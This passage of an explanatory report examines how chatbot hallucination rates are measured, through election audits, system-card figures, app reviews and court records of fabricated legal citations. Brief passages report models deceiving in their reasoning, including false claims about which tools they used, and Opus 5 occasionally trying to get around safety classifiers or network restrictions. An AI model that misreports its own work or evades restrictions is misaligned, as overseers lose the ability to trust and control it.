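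The difference between a chatbot's website and its API can matter a great deal for questions about dates and rules. On the website, the company usually adds hidden instructions to the question, such as today's date and guidance on sensitive subjects, and decides when the model can search the web. Developers who use the API generally have to write their own instructions and turn on search themselves. Without the current date or a search tool, the same model might give a registration deadline from the previous election. The website can also change while the API stays the same. For example, Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice.

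The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable. This was the right check to make, but it was internal, so outsiders can't tell how many questions it covered or whether it measured accuracy. A published comparison would ask the same questions through the API and the website on the same day, several times each because answers vary. Until one exists, Claude's rate of about a third is good evidence of a problem with the version the researchers tested, but the error rate on Claude's public website remains uncertain.

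The questions were fairly realistic. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude's website on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people who discussed the election wanted information, such as how to register. But Google's suggestions reflect what people type into a search engine, and people may phrase questions to a chatbot differently or say more about where they live.

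### How the choice of questions changes the rate

The effect of question choice is easiest to see within a single audit, because each audit has its own grading rules. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports errors in 26% of answers to "evergreen" questions and 44% of answers about breaking news. Error rates also varied by subject, with 27% for the economy, prices and tariffs, and 45% for Iran and war powers. Depending on the questions, an audit could find the same four chatbots wrong about a quarter of the time or nearly half the time.

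Local questions may also be difficult. The think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies and found misinformation in the responses to 34% of its questions, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. The errors included wrong election dates, a false claim that voters needed identification, and invented scandals. The rate is more than twice the 13.9% in the US voting test, but the two groups tested different services and may have graded them differently, so local detail may not explain the whole gap.

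Questions with a false premise test whether an assistant will contradict the user, while the Tow Center's excerpts test whether it can find a particular page and whether it admits when it can't. Neither result can substitute for the other, and an average of the two would not describe any real group of users.

### What the headline figures combine

Several audits also publish a narrower figure that is closer to a hallucination rate.

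| Audit | Headline figure | Narrower figure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | 45% had a significant issue | 20% had a major accuracy issue |
| NewsGuard, July 2025 | 25% failed, including non-responses | 20% repeated a false claim |
| Oumi, February 2026 | 61% were not both correct and fully supported | 9% gave a wrong answer |
| Forum AI, election questions, May 2026 | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% had a factual error |
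| Innovating for the Public Good, all questions, October 2026 | 10.9% had a clear error or misleading claim | 5.1% had a clear factual error |

The Forum AI figures, from Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), show the largest gap in percentage points. More than half of the election answers failed only because of bias or the choice of sources. Quoting the 90% as an error rate would overstate the share of answers with factual errors by a factor of two and a half.

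Incomplete answers cause similar confusion. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the voting answers in one study were incomplete or outdated. Presenting an old deadline as current is a hallucination, but only leaving out a step is not, even if the omission causes a voter trouble.

Even the narrower figures do not separate fabrication from other errors, since a factual error can be an old deadline, a repeated rumor or an invented event. Forum AI came closer by examining quotations, finding that the chatbots had wrongly attributed them to public figures "hundreds of times", with Claude performing worst. In one case, Claude wrongly attributed remarks about campaigning to the Arizona congressman Raúl Grijalva. The count still combines invented quotations with real ones credited to the wrong person, and it cannot be turned into a rate without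 the total number of quotations in the answers.

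## Providers' own measurements and reports from users

Most of the tests so far used questions that outsiders chose, and the donated chat histories that Amani and colleagues studied came from paid volunteers. A provider, the company that runs an assistant, can do better by drawing a random sample of its users' real conversations, grading the answers and estimating how often people receive a false one.

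OpenAI describes its procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team picks messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation only up to the chosen message and has an unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the team grades a sample of the model's actual answers in the same way and compares the rates of misbehavior in the two sets.

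The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a fault in which the model uses web search as a calculator.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 but leaves out much professional use. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API use, Temporary Chats, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded conversations with attached files. When a user asks about an uploaded contract or scientific paper, the assistant can misrepresent it, so these conversations may well have a different hallucination rate from the rest.

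### The GPT-5 measurements

A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and safety, published when the model is released. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with web browsing turned on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for major and minor errors. The results below come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The fast model gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons for longer, replaced o3.

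| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In the first two columns, minor errors count toward the rate for claims but not the rate for answers. The figures for gpt-5-thinking imply about one wrong claim for every three answers. Since fewer than one answer in 20 had a major error, most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers. The card does not give the share of answers with any error, which would be about 29% if errors were independent.

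To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. When staff looked at the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly identify errors that the people had missed. That is some reassurance, but a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the 4.5% error rate measured for gpt-5-thinking. The true error rate could therefore be well above or below 4.5%, depending on whether the grader more often misses errors or flags correct claims. The comparison between models is more reliable, since the same grader scored all four.

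The card's tests with browsing off used public prompts instead of prompts from users. They came from LongFact, which tests detailed answers about objects and concepts, and FActScore, which tests biographies. OpenAI used o3 to list the claims in each answer and check them on the web in batches of ten. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on these prompts, with or without browsing.

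With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking got 0.7% to 1.0% of claims wrong on the public prompts, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The rate on prompts representative of real use was at least four times as high. Real questions may be harder, or one grader may be stricter than the other. In either case, the lower figure is a poor estimate of the error rate ChatGPT's users saw.

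Turning off web browsing affects citations most. In an outside test reported by HumanProgress, GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or garbled half as many citations as GPT-4o but still got 39% of its citations wrong. Many developers use OpenAI's models without a search tool, so some products built on GPT-5 may have error rates closer to this one than to ChatGPT's.

### Later system cards

For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. It found that GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. Its answers contained a major error 5.8% of the time with browsing and 10.9% without.

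The December results also include a new measurement of the original GPT-5 Thinking, in which 1.1% of claims were wrong and 7.3% of answers contained a major error. The August figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The prompts, the grader or the model itself may have changed between the two cards, although the model was nominally the same. Comparing GPT-5's August rate of wrong claims with GPT-5.2's December rate of 0.8% would suggest a fall of more than 80%, but the December measurements alone show a fall of about a quarter.

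OpenAI also broke the prompts down by subject. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and academic essays. If each claim had a 1% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, a report with 100 claims would still have a 63% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

The same card reports one figure from live use. While some users were trying the model before its general release, OpenAI ran a monitor over its written reasoning and found deception 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This is not a hallucination rate, because deception here includes false reports about which tools the model had used, as well as fabricated facts and citations. The monitor can also miss false statements that the reasoning presents as true.

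Error rates can rise on hard tests while falling in live use. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and strictly required an answer in a set format, GPT-5.2 still answered 89% of the time, up from 34% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following the format instruction more strictly.

In 2026, the prompts behind the published figures changed.

| System card | Prompts for the factual-error test | Estimates errors in ordinary use? |
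|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | No |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Hard questions, without web search | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | No |

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured how often the model made any error in the flagged conversations and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones much less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further substantial improvement. It also warns readers not to treat these error rates as production rates, which are expected to be much lower.

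These comparisons may overstate how much a new model has improved. If two models are equally reliable but fail on different questions, the newer one will look better on a test made up of conversations in which the older one failed. OpenAI took the conversations from users of "prior models" but did not specify which models, so it is hard to tell how large this effect is.

The GPT-5.6 card includes one forecast based on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, made by replaying conversations. OpenAI describes the rate of "fabricated facts" as very low and adds that the AI judge for this category has lower precision. If fabrications are that rare, false positives could make up most of the cases counted. The category is also probably much narrower than factual error, because it appears in a list of misaligned behaviors alongside lying about tools and concealing uncertainty.

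### More right answers and more wrong ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, reports results on the public part of AA-Omniscience, an Artificial Analysis test in which models answer questions from memory. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. Its net score was also higher, at 0.49.

Both rates can rise because Opus 5 declined fewer questions. If the increases are percentage points, the model answered 17 more questions in every 100, giving 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. The example below applies these changes to an imaginary older model.

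| Per 100 questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 61 |
| Wrong | 10 | 16 |
| Declined | 40 | 23 |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 17% | 21% |
| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct | 20% | 41% |

The newer model answers more questions correctly, but it is less reliable on the questions it newly attempts. The last row, Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate", doubles because wrong answers increase while the number of questions without a correct answer falls. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the release of Claude Fable 5, gives a real case in which the model ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

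Whether the extra attempts help depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer, so attempting a question raises the expected score if the model has a better than even chance of getting it right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the chance must be above 75%, and the extra attempts in the example succeed only 65% of the time. With wrong answers weighted this way, the older model would score 20 (50 − 3 × 10) and the newer one 13 (61 − 3 × 16). A lawyer who can look up a missing citation but may face sanctions for a false one might reasonably prefer the older model.

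Answering more questions does not always raise a model's net score. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers, but its net score was slightly lower.

A model can also have a lower error rate than a more accurate model if it declines more questions. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model that OpenAI tested, got 31% of all questions wrong, compared with 40% for gpt-5-thinking. But it declined more than half of the questions and got only 11% right, compared with 55% for the larger model. When it did answer, it was wrong 74% of the time, compared with 42% for the larger model.

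None of these results shows how often Claude or ChatGPT misleads someone using web search. Anthropic monitors some use of its models and reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored within the company. Its figure for factual errors, however, comes from the closed-book test.

### Complaints, flags and app reviews

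Users report errors to providers through thumbs-down buttons and complaints, and to the public on social media and in app stores. These reports are valuable for finding kinds of error that no tester thought of. OpenAI, for example, runs tests on flagged conversations. Estimating a hallucination rate from user reports is much harder.

*My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), by Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, is the largest attempt to count complaints about hallucinations in app stores. The study collected 3 million reviews, written between January 2022 and December 2024, of 90 AI apps, including chatbots, study aids and image generators. A search for words such as "bot" and "answer" cut the collection to about 350,000 reviews, and a second search for phrases such as "made up" and "wrong info" cut it to about 20,000. Software ranked these by how likely they were to describe a hallucination. Two researchers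 read the top 1,000 and confirmed that 350 did.

The paper estimates that about 1.75% of the reviews that passed both searches report a hallucination (350 of 20,000). This is a minimum, because people read only 1,000 of those reviews. If 5% of the other 19,000 also described a hallucination, there would be 950 more reports, and the share would be 6.5%. The paper also estimates that its software found 78% of the reports, but that estimate covers only the 1,000 reviews that people read, so it cannot be used to correct the 1.75%.

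The 350 are about one in 8,600 of all 3 million reviews. That is a share of reviews rather than answers, so it isn't an error rate for the apps either. A user may have received thousands of answers before writing one review, and most users probably never write any.

The definition was also broad, and only about half of the 350 reports were clearly about hallucinations in the usual sense. Incorrect facts were described in 38% of reports and fabricated information in 15%. Another 25% concerned nonsensical or irrelevant output, and the rest included repeated words, changes of tone and malformed images.

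Massenon and colleagues also found that the confirmed reports averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features but no hallucination. Annoyance at hallucinations may well explain some of this gap, but the ranking software also gave extra weight to low ratings and angry language. It would therefore have favored unhappy reviewers even if other users had mentioned hallucinations in otherwise favorable reviews.

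### Errors that nobody reports

One of the study's example complaints is about a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England, an error almost any user would notice. A wrong filing deadline or an invented journal article looks much like a correct one, and a user who believes it has no reason to complain. About a month after GPT-5's release, Al-Sibai, in *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, quoted a user who had caught some errors and wondered how many others they had missed by not checking.

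Checking does not catch every error either. In a test by Huang and colleagues, specialists who knew their task was to look for errors still accepted at least 33 of 120 false claims in their own fields. An ordinary user usually knows less about the subject and has less reason to be suspicious.

Complaints can fall while errors increase, because users notice fewer of the convincing errors. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers with obvious errors and 1,000 with convincing ones. Users notice half of the obvious errors and 2% of the convincing ones, and report a tenth of what they notice. The provider receives 50 reports of obvious errors and two of convincing ones. If a new version halves the obvious errors but doubles the convincing ones, reports drop from 52 to 29, while the number of answers with errors rises from 2,000 to 2,500.

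A more prominent feedback button or heavy news coverage can also increase reports without any change in the model. Some reports are wrong, because users may flag true statements that contradict their beliefs.

### What an outsider would need

Providers have the best denominator for calculating hallucination rates, but they also choose the sample, the grader and the figures they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported some unflattering results, and nothing in their published cards shows that they made these choices to look good. But readers still have to take the measurements largely on trust.

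To check a figure such as the 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI picked the prompts, which conversations it excluded and how many answers it graded. The GPT-5 card includes the grading instructions for the public prompts, but its description of the test on representative prompts gives no sample size. Even with perfect grading, estimating a rate near 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 randomly chosen answers. The outsider would also need a hand-labeled sample of claims to correct for the grader's mistakes.

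A provider can compare results over time only if it keeps its method fixed, or runs the old and new methods side by side when the method changes. Williams and colleagues took a step in this direction by freezing their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the production results used for comparison, although they had updated their software after the model's release.

Companies can't publish the conversations for privacy reasons. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five of OpenAI's models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior with those in real traffic. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the estimates were on average within about a factor of three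 of the real rates. If the WildChat estimate were 1%, an error of that size would mean a real rate of about 0.3% or 3%.

WildChat is much less useful for fabricated facts, the category closest to hallucination. Sheahan and Carroll list fabricated facts among six kinds of misbehavior that they associate with tools and long tasks, and the prediction errors for those six were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and they predate deep research agents. The researchers recommend that AI companies help build newer public collections of conversations from consenting users and check them against private traffic. Alternatively, a company could let an auditor choose the sample and the grading rules, work with de-identified conversations on the company's own computers, and publish only the totals.

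## Court decisions as a record of fabrication

Most court decisions are public, unlike the conversations that AI providers measure. When a lawyer or litigant files an invented citation and the judge notices, the decision may describe the citation, the person who filed it and sometimes the software that produced it. Several lawyers and legal publishers now collect or label such decisions.

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in federal court in New York. As Charlotin recounts in the public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge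 P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

Before *Mata*, in May 2023, an Australian appeal court found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, and suggested that he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

### From an assistant's answer to a published decision

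An invented citation enters one of these collections only if an assistant writes it, a person files it, an opponent or judge looks it up, the court mentions it in writing, and a compiler finds the decision.

Courts rarely see the assistant's original answer. An English judge came close to seeing one in a case summarized by the law firm CMS. A written argument cited a 2018 Court of Appeal decision between a person named Chapman and a hospital trust. The two had been in a county court case in 2016, but there was no such appeal. The judge noted that Google's AI Overview could "recreate" the false reference. A search-based assistant can therefore produce this fabrication, but that doesn't prove that the person who filed it had used Google, and the overview may have copied the reference from a web page.

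The person who signs a court filing may not be the one who used the assistant. In *LNU v. Blanche*, two immigration lawyers filed briefs in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, that cited apparently fabricated authorities. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a public list of harms linked to AI, the court thought it probable that unlicensed brief writers had used generative AI. It sanctioned the lawyers for not checking the work and for repeatedly lacking candor about where the errors came from.

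Litigants have a strong reason to check their opponents' citations, because a fake one can discredit the other side. In April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a federal judge for numerous fabricated citations that an opposing firm had found, as the OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026) reports. In other cases, judges or their staff find the errors.

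Courts differ in how much detail they record about suspect citations. The Nebraska Supreme Court took up *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal from March 2026, specifically to address nonexistent and inaccurate citations. Its opinion includes a chart of 22 problematic authorities, according to the tracker Legal AI Governance. One of them combined a real case name with an invented volume, page, ruling and quotations. By contrast, a federal court in Kansas issued only a warning in *Mendez v. City of Topeka* and did not establish whether the brief contained any hallucinations.

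Finally, a compiler has to learn of the decision. Charlotin asks readers to send in cases and often names those who do. Of 50 entries dated January 9 to 23, 2026, ten credit a contributor, and nine of those credit the same person. A UK compiler writing in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, also describes writing up decisions that others send in. A case can take months to reach a database. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the court questioned the lawyers about the citations in October 2025 and sanctioned them in June 2026, and the case was added to the AI Incident Database that July.

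### Rules of entry

Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, includes a decision in his database if the court found or implied that a party relied on material that AI had hallucinated. An opponent's allegation is normally not enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was not confirmed, which he calls a "judgment call". He does not aim to cover all fake citations, since people can also produce them without AI.

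Some entries fit these rules only loosely. *Mendez* is listed although the court made no finding, because Charlotin's own citation checker, PelAIkan, identified at least two hallucinations in the brief. Another entry covers a 2023 incident in Manchester that the Law Society Gazette reported, with a note that it is unclear whether any formal decision exists. In an entry from Brazil, the electoral court fined a lawyer for a submission containing a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Charlotin classifies the fable as a fabricated exhibit or submission, although it is not a false citation.

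Each entry gives the court, date, type of party, AI tool, type of hallucination, outcome and any fine. Hallucination types include fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented material and outdated law, each with a number beside it. These numbers do not always match the notes; the entry for *Mendez*, for example, has a 1 for fabricated case law, but its note mentions at least two hallucinations. Adding up the numbers would therefore not give a reliable total of invented citations.

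Of the 50 January entries, 47 list something fabricated and 17 list something misrepresented. The whole database had passed 2,200 cases by October 2026, and Demir counts 933 (about 42%) in which someone cited a real authority for a point it did not support. Errors involving real sources were more prominent among the published examples from the Stanford-led test, perhaps because those products could search case law and many of the tools in the database may not have been able to. Courts are also more likely to notice a case that nobody can find than a subtly wrong description of a real one.

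Legal publishers label decisions for a different reason, to stop readers from mistaking a fake case for a real one. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) explains how the practice began. Judge Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the *Mata* decision as an example. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake opinion's full text and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days, both companies replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer.

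Westlaw now places an editor's note on decisions that discuss "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel". The new Lexis notice refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and does not mention AI. Lexis also plans to point readers to the first suspect citation and explain the problem, such as a fictional case or a quotation that does not appear in the real case cited.

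Researchers can also find the decisions by searching for these notices, but a count based on either notice's wording could fall simply because the publisher rewrote it. The UNC librarian who wrote the post had set up an alert for Westlaw's notice and learned that its text had changed only when the alert stopped working. When Lexis began introducing its new notice, its search engine did not yet index the text.

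In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a collection with broader inclusion rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, along with related incidents of false citation. Inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly. Lee warns that the total counts research entries, which may not all be separate judgments.

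| Record | What it covers | Treatment of AI as the source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | Decisions from courts worldwide | The court must find or imply it, with some exceptions |
| Westlaw's notice | Decisions on Westlaw that discuss unverified citations | The notice calls AI the likely source |
| Lexis's notice | Decisions on Lexis that refer to unverifiable citations | The notice does not mention AI |
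| Lee's collection | UK cases and related incidents | Confirmed, suspected and disputed |

The differences affect which courts appear in each record. In early June 2026, federal cases made up about 68% of Charlotin's US entries, 76% of the decisions with the older Lexis notice and 81% of those with Westlaw's. Someone who used only the publishers' notices might therefore conclude that the problem is more concentrated in federal courts than Charlotin's database suggests.

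### Who appears in the records

About 60% of Charlotin's US cases involve self-represented litigants and about 40% involve lawyers, according to the UNC Law Library. In Lee's UK collection, 64% of entries involve self-represented parties and 18% involve lawyers. The remaining 18% are mixed or unclear, for example because an adviser whose professional status was unclear prepared the documents. Lee's self-represented category also includes lawyers who represent themselves and companies without a lawyer, so the UK and US percentages are not directly comparable.

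In the UK collection, the Employment Tribunal accounts for 24% of entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21% and the Upper Tribunal for 16%. Many people appear in tribunals without a lawyer, which may help explain the small share of lawyers in Lee's figures.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn at Stanford, is the most detailed analysis of the lawyers. Pfefferkorn downloaded the US entries from Charlotin's database on October 9, 2025, and kept those that involved lawyers or paralegals. Removing a duplicate and two cases that concerned self-represented litigants left 114 cases, with decisions from June 2023 to October 2025. The download also contained 160 cases involving self-represented litigants, which the analysis left out.

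Pfefferkorn read the court orders to learn which side had filed the errors and looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 firms and government offices in total.

| Size of firm or office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| 101 to 1,000 lawyers | 5 | 4% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 2% |
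| Government office | 2 | 2% |

So nine in ten were solo practices or small firms. Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices probably rely on AI because they have heavy workloads and lack support staff. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that a small firm is more likely than a large one to file a fabrication, because small firms may file many more documents overall. Large firms have filed fabrications too, as the Sullivan & Cromwell filing shows.

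The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and from the defendant's in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and probate, where those labels do not fit well. For appeals, Pfefferkorn tried to classify parties by their roles in the original trial.

Five lawyers were involved in more than one of the 114 cases, and one of them was in four within 30 days. The number of cases therefore differs from the number of lawyers who have filed hallucinated material.

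The list also changes. Pfefferkorn found no US prosecutors in it in October 2025, but the January entries include a California case in which a prosecutor had filed fabricated and misrepresented authorities. Pfefferkorn downloaded the data on a Thursday, and by the following Monday Charlotin had added three cases and updated two others. Any percentage from the database therefore needs to include the date of the data.

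### How often the tool is known

Only 34 of the 114 court orders or related records that Pfefferkorn examined identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these cases, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Claude in five, Microsoft Copilot in four, Gemini in three, and Lexis's AI tools in three. Eight other products, including CoCounsel and the search assistant Perplexity, appeared once each.

These figures add up to 47 because some lawyers used several tools. If a lawyer used both ChatGPT and Westlaw, the case counts once for each, even if only one of them produced the false citation. ChatGPT may lead only because more lawyers use it, so its higher count doesn't show that it fabricates more often than the others.

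The January entries in Charlotin's database contain even less information about tools. The tool is listed as "Implied" in 44 of the 50 entries and "Unidentified" in three. Only three entries name a product, and two of those name ChatGPT.

"Implied" can mean that the court inferred the use of AI from the errors. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeal court could find almost none of the cases cited in a self-represented litigant's supplemental brief. The judges suggested that an AI tool was responsible, warned against relying on such tools, and then decided the appeal. The inference is reasonable when so many cases do not exist, but it does not show which chatbot was used or whether it searched the web.

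Courts often have little reason to find out which tool a litigant used. In 20 of the January entries, the only outcome was a warning, and a judge can warn a litigant to check citations without knowing the tool. The tool is more likely to become known when a court considers punishment and orders the person to explain how the document was written.

### Cases involving legal research tools

*United States v. Farris* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of errors in a brief that a lawyer wrote with a current research product. John Farris had appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, to challenge a sentence increase for a leading role in drug trafficking.

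The judges first suspected AI because the file containing the main brief was called "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI product. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. One was attributed to the commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions. The judges searched for similar wording in other legal sources and found none, so these did not appear to be real quotations with the wrong citations.

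The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court had reversed a sentence increase like Farris's in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld the increase. It also said the court had removed the increase in *United States v. Anthony* because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone else. In fact, the defendant had conceded directing and supervising others, and the court had removed the increase because of how the lower court had counted the participants.

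All three cited sources were real, so looking up the citations alone would not have exposed any of these errors.

The court then ordered the lawyer to supply a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority and to explain who had written the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyer replied that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which the lawyer had then worked on for six hours. The lawyer reported preparing the reply brief in the same way, conceded that AI had produced the three quotations and admitted not checking them adequately.

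The judges removed the lawyer from the case, refused payment for work on the appeal and sent the opinion to officials who could consider discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

The file name and the lawyer's admission tie these errors to CoCounsel much more firmly than most decisions tie an error to a product. But the opinion does not reproduce CoCounsel's first draft or list the documents it retrieved, so it is unclear whether CoCounsel failed to find the two decisions or found them and described them wrongly. Setting aside the quotations that the lawyer attributed to AI, the opinion also does not establish whether the six hours of editing introduced any of the errors. The AI Incident Database lists CoCounsel as an "alleged" implicated system, which is cautious given the admission.

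The evidence from other cases is thinner. Demir mentions *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal court in New York reviewed filings in October 2026. The person who wrote the filings had admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. That admission alone does not show what the tool got wrong or whether it invented any cases.

The January entry for *Gharavi v. Google* lists Bloomberg Law, another legal research service, as the tool. A declaration had cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case. According to Charlotin, the court attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg and denied sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. The entry does not mention an AI feature, so the citation might have come from one or from an ordinary error in Bloomberg's database.

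*Gharavi* may also be a reason to treat a court's account of an error's source with caution. Relying on a respected research service may look more excusable than relying on a general chatbot, so a lawyer who used both has some reason to emphasize the research service. Most lawyers may well report their tools honestly, but a court may accept an explanation without testing it. To attribute an error confidently, a researcher would want the prompt, the tool's answer, the documents it retrieved and the final brief.

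The ten mentions of Westlaw, Lexis and CoCounsel in Pfefferkorn's analysis have the same weakness. They may come from fewer than ten cases, and the count does not separate cases where the research tool produced the error from those where the lawyer also used another assistant. *Farris* remains the strongest of these examples because the lawyer identified both the product and the false quotations.

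### When nobody establishes that AI was responsible

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defense brief cited two fictitious cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that he or she had not checked them enough, but could not explain how they got into the brief. The lawyer said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section. The court removed the citations and the arguments based on them, referred the lawyer for possible discipline, and did not determine where the citations came from.

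Axis Intelligence, which publishes a tracker of incidents involving language models, included *State v. Smith* among 48 documented incidents, although the tracker's own rules exclude decisions that identify false citations without establishing their origin. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system involved.

Axis Intelligence says that a text-matching rule and an AI model screen decisions, and that the model must supply an exact quotation from the document. Editors can also add entries themselves, and Newsroom America could not determine which route this entry had taken. The quotation requirement would not have prevented the error, because a sentence in which a lawyer denies using AI also contains the words "generative artificial intelligence".

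The denial does not settle whether AI produced the cases either. A lawyer can truthfully deny using AI and still file its output, for example after copying a passage from a colleague's draft or another brief. The lawyer could also be mistaken or lying. Human error is possible too, but it less easily explains two nonexistent cases, since the mistakes that Liu and colleagues listed from older briefs were mostly small slips. AI is a plausible source, but the decision does not establish that the cases came from it.

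News coverage can overstate a court's certainty. After *Prososki*, Nebraska Public Media called the filings "AI-authored" in its headline, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026), but the court's phrase, quoted in the article, was "potentially AI-generated". A compiler who relied on the headline would record a confirmed case of AI use.

| Case | Evidence about AI | Conclusion about AI |
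|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Farris* | File name and the lawyer's admission | The lawyer used CoCounsel |
| *LNU v. Blanche* | The court questioned the lawyers, who were not candid about the source | Use by brief writers was "probable" |
| *Prososki v. Regan* | The opposing party attributed the errors to AI | The brief was "potentially AI-generated" |
| *State v. Smith* | The lawyer denied using AI and could not explain the errors | None |

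All four decisions could go into a collection of false citations, but only *Farris* clearly belongs in a list of confirmed failures by a particular AI product. Courts can leave the source of the citations unresolved in the other three because a lawyer's duty to check citations does not depend on how they were produced, a point the Nebraska court repeated in *State v. Smith*. But people studying AI need to know the source, so a database should record separately whether the cited material exists and how strong the evidence is that AI produced the citation.

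## What court counts can and cannot show about frequency

The number of decisions in a database such as Charlotin's rises when people file more fabricated citations. It also rises when judges notice more of them, or when the compiler finds more of the decisions. The total is a product of seven factors:

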